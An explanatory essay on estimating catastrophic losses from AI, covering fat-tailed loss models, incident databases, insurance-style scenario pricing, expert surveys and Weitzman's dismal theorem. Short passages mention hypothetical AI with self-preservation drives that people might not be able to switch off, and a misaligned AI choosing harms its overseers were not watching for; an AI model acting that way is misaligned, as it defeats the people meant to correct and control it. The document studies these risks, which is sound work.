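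Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, offers a mathematical model of how a sudden jump might affect losses. A quantity r, which could stand for a system's computing power or autonomy, varies randomly. While r is below a threshold c, the system is stable and the loss is zero. Above c, the system jumps to a different state and causes harm. Perrier treats two versions of the model together, but they have different implications for the tail:

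- **Losses explode at the threshold.** Here the loss is proportional to (r − c)^(−k), so it grows without limit as r approaches c from above. To cause a loss greater than y, r has to land in a narrow band just above c, and the width of that band shrinks in proportion to y^(−1/k). If r is about equally likely to take any value near c, the losses have a fat tail with an index of 1/k.
- **Losses grow beyond the threshold.** Here the loss is proportional to (r − c)^k, so extreme losses require extreme values of r. The losses have a fat tail only if r does. If r has a tail index of a, the losses have a tail index of a/k.

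The explosive version implies, strangely, that the worst AI disasters would come from systems that had barely crossed the threshold, and that systems far beyond it would do less damage. The other version seems more natural, and it includes Perrier's main example, where the system's state moves in proportion to the square root of r − c. If the loss is the square of that movement, it is proportional to r − c and has the same tail as r.

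So a threshold can make harm arrive suddenly without making its tail fatter. Perrier gives no data on losses or the distribution of r, and the model's fat tails follow from its assumptions about both.

### Misuse

AI could also give a few people destructive power that once required a large organization. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company restricted access at first so that defenders could fix the flaws. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that experts fear future models will also have dangerous abilities in synthetic biology.

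Misuse is already common. In the MIT tracker, 567 of the 1,498 incidents fall under malicious actors, more than under any other category. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) found that malicious use was a frequent cause of harm among the 499 incidents they studied. Most of those incidents harmed people other than the system's user, so a user's caution offers limited protection.

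The number of past incidents may be a poor guide to the risk of an extreme attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in the world would commit a mass killing if they knew how, but only one of them knows how. If AI gave that knowledge to 1 in 20 of them, about 50 people would be able to attack. Incident databases would show no change until one of them acted. Better defenses could offset some or all of the increase in risk, as Anthropic's early access for defenders was meant to do for security flaws.

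### Why nobody can estimate the tail index yet

Reporting bias would be a problem even if the databases put a dollar figure on every loss they record. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report their collisions, so Abraham and colleagues could check the media-based AI Incident Database against those reports. The monthly counts from the two sources had a correlation of only 0.12. After the self-driving company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its collisions fell to nearly zero, but the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose.

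If larger losses are more likely to make the news, the recorded tail will look fatter than the real one. When the chance that a loss of size x is reported grows in proportion to x^b, a true tail index of α is recorded as α − b. Suppose α is 1.5 and a loss 100 times larger is 10 times as likely to be reported, so b is 0.5. The recorded index is then 1, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the mean is infinite. The distortion disappears for losses so large that the media always report them, but there are few of those to study.

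Other gaps could make the tail look thinner. Companies have reasons to hide embarrassing failures, including expensive ones. Li and colleagues add that incident databases usually record single events, so they tend to miss harms that build up over years, such as damage to the environment or the loss of creative skills. But the researchers' method may exaggerate some harms, because they assumed the worst when a report left the outcome unclear. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong.

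The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence. Suppose the 1,498 incidents in the MIT tracker were independent losses from a power law with α = 0.65, in the middle of the published range for cyber losses. If the smallest losses were $1 million, the chance of seeing no loss above $10 billion would be only 2 percent, so the lack of one would be strong evidence against such a fat tail. If the smallest losses were $10,000, the chance would be 83 percent, and the lack of one would be almost no evidence against it. The databases don't record which minimum is closer to the truth.

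More years of data will help less than usual because AI systems keep changing. As of July 2026, the length of the tasks that AI agents could complete on their own was doubling about every four months. A tail index estimated from losses caused by early chatbots may not apply to agents that can move money or run equipment.

### Cyber losses, pandemics and wars

Without good data on AI, analysts can look to harms with longer records. Cyber losses are probably the closest comparison, because they too come from shared software and deliberate attacks. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. But AI agents are moving into vehicles, buildings and factories, where a failure can injure people as well as disrupt computers.

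Pandemics show how large a harm can become when it spreads by itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts US losses from COVID-19 at about $20 trillion, compared with about $150 billion for the September 11 attacks. If someone used AI to create a new virus, the record of past pandemics would help in estimating the possible death toll, but not the chance of such an attack. That record is less relevant to malicious instructions that spread between AI agents, because software can spread much faster than a virus and developers can repair many copies of it at once.

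In both war and AI misuse, people cause harm on purpose and adapt to each other's actions. But governments usually have to mobilize large forces to kill on the scale of a war, and AI might weaken that constraint. Learning about a tail can also take a long time. Even with 180 years of data on wars, Clauset could not tell whether the relative peace after the Second World War was more than luck.

The answer depends largely on what AI is compared with. With a minimum loss of $1 million and a tail index of 0.65, as for cyber losses, about 1 incident in 400 would cost more than $10 billion. With an index of 1.5, the top of the published range for earthquakes, 1 in a million would. Cyberattacks, pandemics and wars are also well known partly because of their extremes, so choosing them biases the comparison toward a heavy tail. Someone who compared AI with ordinary defective products would probably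 expect a thinner tail.

The more alarming comparisons have some support because AI shares some causes of harm with those fields, especially reliance on the same software and deliberate attackers. This is a good reason for policymakers to include a fat-tailed scenario in their analysis, but it doesn't justify borrowing a particular tail index from another field.

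## How can losses be estimated for AI disasters that have never happened?

Comparisons with cyberattacks and pandemics give some idea of how heavy the tail of AI losses might be, but analysts can't use them to identify what could go wrong. *Dark Speculation* treats this as the central difficulty in estimating catastrophic losses from frontier AI. A regulator reviewing a new drug may not know how often it will damage patients' livers, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it leads to. Some AI harms have been neither observed nor imagined, so nobody can list every possible outcome, as a probability distribution requires. People also tend to assume that the worst event they know of is the worst that can happen, which Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

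Analysts can still estimate losses from the disasters they can imagine. They can write detailed scenarios for insurance specialists to price, or ask AI experts directly for probabilities.

### Pricing imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* sorts disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. It proposes a procedure for moving disasters out of the unimagined group:

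1. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a nonprofit, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe. The story names the people and AI systems involved, puts their actions in order, and includes at least one point where a different action would have prevented the disaster.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely the event is and how much it would cost.
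3. The underwriters also update their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a single expected loss for decision-makers, publishes it with the story, and starts on another story.

In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then ride in. Writing out the steps shows where someone could intervene, even if the probability estimate is wrong. For instance, the AI company could flag the request, and security agencies could then check laboratories for the materials.

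The calculation uses a standard insurance model called the compound Poisson process. Disasters of a given type strike at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year, and each one causes a loss of random size. The total loss in a year is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

where N is the number of disasters that year and each Z is the loss from one of them. If the average loss per disaster is L, the expected yearly loss is λ × L. The following example uses invented numbers.

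| Type of event | Yearly rate (λ) | Average loss (L) | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI failures (observed) | 2 | $50 million | $100 million |
| Failure of a widely used model (imagined) | 1 in 50 | $5 billion | $100 million |
| AI-assisted attack on the power grid (imagined) | 1 in 500 | $100 billion | $200 million |

The procedure gives a total of $400 million a year, while an analyst who relies only on history gets $100 million. The paper allows for analysts who sometimes think of an imagined risk by themselves, with probability π. On average, such an analyst's estimate is then too low by

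(1 − π) × λ × L

for each imagined risk. If π is one quarter, the shortfall in the example is $225 million. The history-only estimate also makes losses look too steady. Even if a grid attack always cost exactly $100 billion, the possibility of one would give yearly losses a standard deviation of about $4.5 billion. The paper adds that the procedure helps most in its early rounds if other analysts get better at noticing these risks over time.

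This result is weaker than it looks because the formula measures the shortfall against the underwriters' estimates, not the true expected loss. Suppose the real chance of a grid attack is 1 in 5,000 a year, so the underwriters have overestimated it tenfold. The procedure's figure is then $180 million above the true expected loss of $220 million, while the history-only figure is $120 million below it. The paper's claim that even biased speculation is better than none, if it keeps producing new scenarios, therefore holds only when the underwriters' numbers are reasonably accurate.

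*Dark Speculation* guards against exaggeration by keeping the writers and the underwriters separate, so that the underwriters can give a frightening but far-fetched story a very low probability. The model assumes they have the skill to do this. That may be optimistic, since underwriters usually learn from past claims, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects traditional actuarial models to struggle to keep pace with frontier AI.

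Without a cap on losses, the model works only if the tail index is above 1, and its comparison of variances works only if the index is above 2. The model also treats disasters as independent, although the paper acknowledges that real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new method, and that damage to a power grid can spread to transport and finance.

A very detailed scenario, such as an attack on a particular subway line on a particular morning, will almost certainly never happen exactly as written, so the underwriters have to estimate the probability of a wider class of similar events. If they draw that class too narrowly, the probability will be close to zero. If two classes overlap, adding their expected losses counts some damage twice.

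Neither estimate covers disasters that nobody has imagined. An analyst who has worked through a hundred scenarios may wrongly feel that little is missing. The paper also suggests that a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) might choose harmful actions that people had not thought of and so were not watching for. Keeping some scenarios secret would help against such a system but would also prevent outsiders from checking them.

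### The US Treasury's terrorism exercise

The procedure extends an exercise that the US government already runs. Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program after the September 11 attacks so that the government would share the largest terrorism losses with insurers. Since 2016, the Treasury has collected data from insurers in an annual "data call", in which it asks them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack, among other things. Taking part became mandatory in 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90 percent of the relevant companies respond.

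The US Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) required insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack. In the scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo jet after it takes off from Dulles airport and blow it up over Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. The blast damages 11 of them. At the same time, the group uses malware to shut down a large cloud provider, whose services return in stages over a week. Insurers had to report losses from property damage and injured workers separately from losses under cyber policies. The Treasury estimated the form would take about 90 hours to complete.

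The Treasury told each insurer to estimate its losses from an attack on whichever cloud provider would cost that insurer the most. The insured losses totaled about $14.6 billion, 88 percent of which were cyber losses, according to Recamara (2026), in *TRIA has never paid a claim*. The total depends heavily on those instructions. Insurers may have assumed attacks on different providers, so the total may exceed the loss from any single attack. But it also leaves out legal liability, fines, and losses that insurance would not cover. The TRIA program has never had to pay a claim, so nobody has been able to compare its estimates with the cost of a real attack.

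*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026), which shares its lead author with *Dark Speculation*, proposes that the government run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. The essay argues that private efforts would be smaller. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market that has long studied disaster scenarios, had 57 participating underwriting firms in 2023, while the Treasury's exercise involved an estimated 700 or more companies in 2017. The terrorism program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, not counting the insurers' own time.

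Unlike a bomb in one city, an AI catastrophe could be global and could set off further disasters. Carpenter and colleagues accept that this is a serious concern, but they reply that insurers already study similar damage, and that a pandemic or a cloud failure costs much the same whether or not AI helped cause it. They also point out that terrorism seemed uninsurable in autumn 2001 and now has a thriving insurance market.

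The reply is convincing for the size of losses but not for their probability. On the Treasury's form, insurers estimate how much the attack would cost but not how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues also argue that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. An exact copy of the terrorism exercise could not do that, because it would list very large costs without showing which of them deserve attention. An AI version would need to collect probabilities as well, and the terrorism program offers no evidence that insurers can supply them.

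### Asking experts for probabilities

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided the probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to late 2030. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale intangible harm such as a global collapse of democracy.

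The experts estimated the probability of catastrophe from 24 risks under two scenarios. If companies and governments continued their existing practices and added no new AI safeguards, the average estimate was at least 10 percent for 18 of the risks. The highest was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With what the researchers called pragmatic mitigations, five risks remained above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. All 24 remained above 5 percent.

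These numbers are easy to misread because the definition of catastrophe covers very different events. The US Department of Transportation uses a value of $14.2 million per expected death, at which a million deaths amount to $14.2 trillion, or 142 times the $100 billion financial threshold. An expert who gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe may have been thinking mostly of a very costly computer failure that killed few people or none.

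The probabilities can't be added up either, because the categories overlap. As Saeri and colleagues explain, a biological weapon made with AI's help could count both as misuse and as a dangerous capability. Another of the 24 risks, competition between AI developers, is mainly a cause of other harms on the list. It would therefore be wrong to treat the 18 risks as independent and calculate that, if each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent.

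The 95 percent confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9 to 26.4 percent. This interval measures how precisely the study estimated the experts' average opinion, not how much they disagreed or whether they were right. If 100 experts had rated this risk, for example, an interval of that width would imply that their answers had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of what experts believe and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks above or below 10 percent.

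### Why experts disagree

Debate does not seem to bring expert estimates much closer. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to change each other's views on the risk of human extinction. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The general forecasters' median was 0.38 percent, and three quarters of them gave 1 percent or less. Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

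*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly. Others expected advanced AI to act as an agent with its own drives, including self-preservation. AI safety researchers rated the statement about turning AI off 1.3 on average, while academics rated it 2.9, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

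The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the literature on AI safety. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with many different goals would all find it useful to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Field suggests that explaining such concepts would improve the debate. But the survey cannot show that unfamiliarity makes people less worried, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The sample was also small, and only about 10 percent of the people contacted replied. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program.

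The clusters make an average estimate hard to interpret. Suppose half of a panel thinks AI is a tool and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, while the other half thinks it is an agent and puts the chance at 20 percent. The average is about 10 percent, which nobody on the panel believes. A policymaker would learn more from the two groups' separate estimates and the assumption that divides them. The same division could affect scenario pricing, because an underwriter who believes people can always switch AI off would give almost no weight to a loss-of-control scenario.

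### The case against using these probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of this kind. Their essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considers three ways a forecaster could justify a probability of human extinction from AI:

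- **From past events.** Car insurers can study accidents involving similar drivers, but human extinction from AI has no similar events to study. Comparisons with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution say nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- **From theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. There is no comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond.
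- **From personal judgment.** A forecaster with a good record might deserve trust without giving a full explanation. But a good record on elections doesn't show skill at predicting extinction, and the estimates in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of 100 or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that track records are a very poor way to identify forecasters who exaggerate rare risks. In their example, a forecaster knows the true probability of every event but never gives an estimate below 1 percent. They calculate that showing reliably that this forecaster is worse than a perfect one would take about a hundred million forecasts under a standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another common rule. Some scoring rules also penalize forecasters much more for dismissing an event that then happens than for exaggerating a risk, which encourages high estimates.

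The numbers are so large partly because few of the questions the two imaginary forecasters answer concern rare events. A test made up only of rare events would be much quicker. If someone gave a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events that really had a one-in-a-million chance, probably none would happen, and by the rule of three that would cast serious doubt on the 1 percent estimate. This weakens the claim that exaggeration is undetectable, but it doesn't show that forecasts of extinction are reliable, because someone who does well on 300 other kinds of rare event might not be accurate about extinction.

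Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on grounds of political legitimacy that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, a government that wants to stop companies from releasing AI models openly owes those companies a better explanation than a forecaster's guess. They do not object to forecasting as academic research, or to private companies using the results.

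A common reply is that a government still makes a judgment when it declines to estimate. Suppose a safeguard costing $100 million a year would reliably prevent the $100 billion attack on the power grid. A regulator who rejects it because the benefit is too small is acting as if the yearly chance of an attack is below 1 in 1,000. Leaving the attack out of the calculation treats that chance as zero, which has no better basis than the forecasters' numbers.

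This reply shows that policy choices imply something about probability, but not that anyone knows what the probability is. It also applies only to regulators who weigh expected costs and benefits. A regulator could reject the safeguard on the principle that the state needs stronger proof to restrict people than to leave them alone. Someone who accepts that principle can consistently refuse to act on a guess, but will sometimes leave the public exposed to a real risk.

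Another reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about extinction, while many possible AI disasters are less unusual. Records of cyberattacks and pandemics are a limited guide to AI, but they provide more evidence than anyone has about extinction.

### What the estimates can support

Estimates of a disaster's cost are useful even without an estimate of its probability. A government can use them to work out how much emergency money or hospital capacity it would need, and an insurer can check whether it would survive the losses.

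Expert probabilities can help rank risks, since the same people judged all of them on the same scale and any general tendency to exaggerate would affect most of the list. But the ranking is only precise enough to sort risks into broad groups. In the Delphi study, experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 16.6 percent for competition between developers. The confidence intervals for these estimates overlapped, and the two risks had identical average severity scores.

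The numbers can also be used in sensitivity tests, in which an analyst changes an uncertain input to see whether the decision changes. Suppose experts agree only that the yearly chance of the grid attack lies between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500. The expected loss is then between $20 million and $200 million a year. A safeguard that prevents the attack is worth buying anywhere in that range if it costs $10 million a year, but nowhere in it at $300 million. At $100 million, it is worth buying only if the yearly chance is above 1 in 1,000. The experts don't agree on whether it is, so a regulator would need better evidence or a different kind of argument.

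The evidence does not support treating a single number, such as an average of expert opinions, as a measured risk. Some economists have used such probabilities to recommend how much to spend on AI safety, and their results are only as reliable as those probabilities. A law that imposed duties on any system with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would have the same weakness, because a different panel of experts or a slightly different definition of catastrophe could change which systems it covered.

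## Does a fat tail make cost-benefit analysis break down?

A fat tail can make cost-benefit analysis break down by producing an infinite answer, but only if each further loss hurts people much more than the last and nothing limits how much they can lose. If the analyst sets a limit, the answer is finite but may depend mostly on that limit. The economist Martin Weitzman proved a result of this kind for climate change in 2009 and called it the dismal theorem.

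### How the dismal theorem works

The theorem accounts for the fact that a little extra consumption (food, housing, medical care and everything else people use) is worth more to a poor society than to a rich one. Economists call the value of this extra consumption marginal utility. A common formula sets it at c^(−η), where c is consumption as a share of today's level and η (eta) measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, a typical choice, a society that has lost half its consumption values an extra unit 4 times as much as people do today, and one that has lost 99 percent values it 10,000 times as much.

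Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much people should give up now to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the distant future. Apart from discounting, the answer is the expected marginal utility of consumption at that time. The argument has three steps:

1. **Start with a known risk.** Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution centered on today's level, with a known standard deviation s. Expected marginal utility is then exp(η²s²/2), which is finite. With η = 2, it is 7.4 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2, and about 66 million when s is 3.
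2. **Admit that s is unknown.** The analyst has a limited number of observations and a vague prior belief about s. Under the prior that Weitzman uses, the probability of a very large s falls only as a power of s, even after the analyst has taken the data into account. Averaging over all the possible values of s therefore gives the fat-tailed Student t distribution described earlier.
3. **Average marginal utility over the same values of s.** The quantity exp(η²s²/2) grows faster than any power of s shrinks, so the average is infinite.

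More observations make large values of s less likely, but no finite number of them makes the average finite. Taken literally, the result means that no price is too high for a small, certain improvement in the future. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) describes an extreme version, in which society should spend close to 100 percent of its income on cutting emissions. Neither Pindyck nor Weitzman recommends this. Weitzman reads the theorem as a warning that an analysis's conclusion can depend mostly on how it treats the worst outcomes, including whether it leaves them out.

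### A smaller version

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, simplifies the theorem by assuming a fat tail in consumption itself instead of in its logarithm. Suppose that near zero the probability density of c is proportional to c^(a−1). A smaller a puts more probability on terrible outcomes. (In the terms used earlier, a is the tail index of 1/c.) Expected marginal utility is then the integral of

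c^(a−1) × c^(−η) = c^(a−η−1)

down to c = 0, which is finite only if a is greater than η. This is a milder condition than in the original theorem, where the result is infinite for any positive η.

If a = 1.5, η = 2 and c can be anything between 0 and 1, expected marginal utility is about 27 when the analyst ignores all outcomes below c = 0.01, and about 297 when the analyst ignores only those below 0.0001. The outcomes between these cutoffs, in which society loses 99 to 99.99 percent of its consumption, have a combined probability of about 1 in 1,000 but account for more than 90 percent of the larger figure. With a = 3, the same change of cutoff raises the result only from 2.97 to 3.00.

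Nordhaus uses the term "strong tail dominance" for cases where the answer never settles as rarer events are included, and illustrates it with a building code. Planners first work out how far from a fault line people should build, considering only earthquakes that happen at least once a century, then repeat the calculation with rarer and rarer earthquakes included. Usually the safe distance soon stops changing much. Under strong tail dominance it keeps growing, from 100 meters to 200, 400, 1,000 and so on, so the planners can never settle on a distance. Nordhaus also describes weak tail dominance, where rare events matter a lot but the answer eventually settles.

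### Is the tail fat enough?

Nordhaus looked for evidence in past economic collapses. He measured how far output per person fell over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. For falls of at least about 15 percent, the tail index was 4.2, well above the threshold of 2 at which the calculation would fail if η = 2. He concluded that the tail is not fat enough for the dismal theorem to apply.

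The evidence is weaker for the deepest collapses, which matter most here. For falls of more than 70 percent, the estimated index was 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, so the true value could easily be below 2. Nordhaus adds that this standard error is too small because the ten-year periods overlap. He also notes that the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. A country whose economy has collapsed can also import food and borrow from its neighbors, which the whole world could not do.

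Another way to avoid the infinity is to show that the uncertain quantity has an upper limit. Nordhaus used an Antarctic ice core covering 400,000 years to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. Weitzman had already answered that limiting the temperature would not limit the harm, since nobody knows how much damage such warming would do. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, similarly points out that the usual formulas for climate damage have people still consuming something at temperatures that would boil their blood. If consumption can reach zero, any positive probability of that outcome makes expected welfare infinitely bad whenever η is 1 or more.

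But a fat tail in temperature is not enough to cause trouble either, as Weitzman (2011) acknowledges in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Under a damage formula from one well-known climate model, 10°C of warming costs 19 percent of output. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year for two centuries, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. With damage that mild, even a fat-tailed temperature forecast hardly affects policy. The tail that matters is the tail of harm to people, which depends on the physical hazard, the damage it does and how much people mind the damage.

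Critics have also questioned the prior for s. Millner points out that maximum entropy, another standard method for choosing a prior, gives an exponential distribution, and argues that the forecast would then have a thin tail. In the version above, the average would still be infinite, because exp(η²s²/2) grows faster than an exponential prior shrinks. An upper limit on s would make the average finite, but someone would have to justify the limit.

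### Can marginal utility be infinite?

Nordhaus's most intuitive objection is to suppose governments could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay whether the chance of a strike is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 10^1,000,000. But societies accept tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus concludes that the formula for utility must be wrong near zero consumption.

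Pindyck agrees that marginal utility should become very large as people approach starvation, but not infinite. He compares two forecasts of warming, one exponential and one with a fat tail, which both give about a 10 percent chance of more than 4.5°C. Consumption falls as temperature rises, η is 2, and marginal utility stops rising once the loss reaches a chosen level. Pindyck's formulas give these values for expected marginal utility:

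| Loss of consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Exponential forecast | Fat-tailed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 83 percent | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 90 percent | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 94 percent | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 99 percent | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| No limit | 13.0 | infinite |

In the first two rows, the thin-tailed forecast gives the stronger case for cutting emissions because it puts more probability on moderately bad warming, which is already very harmful in this example. Pindyck concludes that a thin-tailed risk can also justify strong policy if catastrophe is reasonably likely and the policy would do enough to prevent it.

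The table also supports Weitzman's main reply. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), he agrees that it is easy to remove the infinity, but argues that the answer then depends on how the analyst removed it. Raising the limit from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the fat-tailed result by five and leaves the thin-tailed, exponential one almost unchanged. The fat-tailed result therefore depends on whether an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable between a 90 percent loss and a 99 percent loss, and few people have a firm view about that.

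Millner accepts the objection to infinite marginal utility and suggests a smoother replacement. His formula in effect adds a fixed amount to everyone's consumption, so marginal utility stays finite even at zero consumption. In an example with η = 4, the result varies by a factor of about 100 million as the parameter that sets this amount rises from 0.001 to 1. Millner favors values above 1 because the result is fairly stable there. But a value of 1 is equivalent to adding four times today's consumption. People who had lost everything would then value an extra unit only 2.4 times as much as people do today, which seems far too low for people who are starving.

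Millner shows that society as a whole may have no finite limit even if every individual has one. Suppose people differ in how much they fear catastrophe, and a planner adds up everyone's expected utility. If the most fearful people are fearful enough, they can make the total infinitely bad, however few they are. The result requires some people to have almost unlimited fear, which may be unrealistic. But it counts against Nordhaus's use of small asteroid budgets as evidence of what society would pay, because the few officials who set those budgets are unlikely to include the most fearful people.

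### Removing a risk and shifting its odds

The dismal theorem is about the value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption and, as Nordhaus points out, includes no policy. A regulator has to compare outcomes with and without a rule, and most rules only make a disaster somewhat less likely.

Weitzman avoids the infinity by setting a floor on consumption, below which society counts as dead, and linking it to something like the value of a statistical life for civilization as a whole. If this value is 100 times yearly consumption, society would give up about 1 percent of a year's consumption to reduce the probability of its own destruction by 1 in 10,000. Weitzman notes that estimates for individual lives are roughly 100 times consumption per person, and that the figure for civilization is presumably much higher.

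If such a catastrophe has a 0.5 percent chance of happening and η = 2, Weitzman's formulas give the following maximum payments as shares of consumption. Weitzman himself reports the 83 percent figure.

| Value of civilization (multiple of consumption) | Floor on consumption (share of today's) | To remove the risk | To cut it from 0.5 to 0.495 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 percent | 33 percent | 0.5 percent |
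| 1,000 | 0.1 percent | 83 percent | 4.8 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.01 percent | 98 percent | 33 percent |

The smaller cut in risk is never worth everything society has, and at the lowest value it is worth about as much as an ordinary government program. But the payment for it varies by a factor of more than 60 down the column, while the payment to remove the risk only triples. For a small change in the odds, the right payment is roughly the value of civilization times the reduction in probability, so a tenfold error in either makes the payment about ten times too large or too small.

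Society also need not give up everything just because the first unit saved has infinite value. Millner credits this point to Horowitz and Lange, and to Karp. In the small version above, with a = 1.5 and η = 2, suppose that each unit people save today is certain to add one unit to future consumption, and that they care equally about both periods. The first unit saved has infinite value because it rules out zero future consumption. Each further unit is worth less, and the best amount to save is about 28 percent of today's consumption.

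Millner replies that real climate policies change the odds of different levels of future consumption but can't guarantee anyone a minimum. He distinguishes three cases, in which the benefit of extra spending is finite at every level of spending, finite only above some minimum level, or infinite at every level. In the third case, no amount short of everything is enough. His example uses a published estimate of the tail of climate sensitivity and the damage formula from the climate model mentioned above. If cutting emissions does not make the tail thinner, expected welfare is infinitely bad at every level of spending once η reaches 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper damage formula, this happens once η reaches about 1.15. Both thresholds are below the usual value of 2, so adding a policy to the model does not always remove the problem.

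However, the worst outcomes may have no effect on the decision. Nordhaus gives the example of asteroids so large that no policy could stop them. They do the same damage with or without a defense program, so they cancel out when a government compares the two. A rule that requires human review of AI-written insurance letters might likewise have no effect on the chance of an AI-designed pandemic. The regulator could then judge the rule on its ordinary costs and benefits, even if the pandemic risk has a very fat tail.

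Society also has more than one catastrophe to prevent. Nordhaus warned that if people accepted the theorem, they would face a series of infinitely bad possibilities. Weitzman calls this guilt by association, since other dangers are no reason to ignore climate change. Pindyck offers a more useful version of the objection. If people would pay 10 percent of national income to prevent any one of twelve possible catastrophes alone, they still could not pay 120 percent to prevent them all, so they would have to pay less for each when considering all twelve. An estimate of what society should spend to prevent an AI catastrophe is therefore likely to be too high if it ignores pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

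### What carries over to AI

In 2009, Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen other possible catastrophes on the scale of climate change. He thought climate change was more worrying than the others but said this might be little more than intuition. He compared them by asking how much data and background knowledge limit the probability of disaster. For asteroids, astronomers know the orbits and the record of past collisions. For genetically modified crops, he argued that natural selection has already tried countless mutations, so an artificial plant is unlikely to overrun wild ones.

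AI does badly on both tests, so forecasts of an AI catastrophe depend heavily on prior beliefs. This part of Weitzman's argument applies best to AI. If anything, AI analysts are in a worse position than climate scientists, who have basic physics and 800,000 years of data on greenhouse gases.

The theorem's infinite result carries over less well to AI. It arises because survivors with almost nothing would place enormous value on having a little more. If AI killed everyone, there would be no survivors, and the loss would be a large but fixed amount. For example, valuing 8 billion lives at the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million each gives a loss of about $114 quadrillion. A 1 in a million chance of extinction each year is then an expected loss of $114 billion a year, and a 1 in a billion chance is $114 million a year. These amounts are finite, but they depend on a probability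 that forecasters dispute.

The size of the loss is also disputed, because the $114 quadrillion counts only people alive today. Millner argues that economists who study catastrophes should say openly how they treat changes in population. Weitzman's model in effect looks at average welfare, so a few miserable survivors count as much as billions would. Millner prefers critical-level utilitarianism, which multiplies the number of people by how far their average welfare exceeds a chosen minimum. This gives less weight to outcomes with few survivors and makes an infinite result much less likely. Extinction is still a large loss under this method, because an analyst who also counts future generations has to include all the good lives that would never happen. Treating extinction as the largest possible loss is also an assumption, since a future in which huge numbers of people suffer might be worse.

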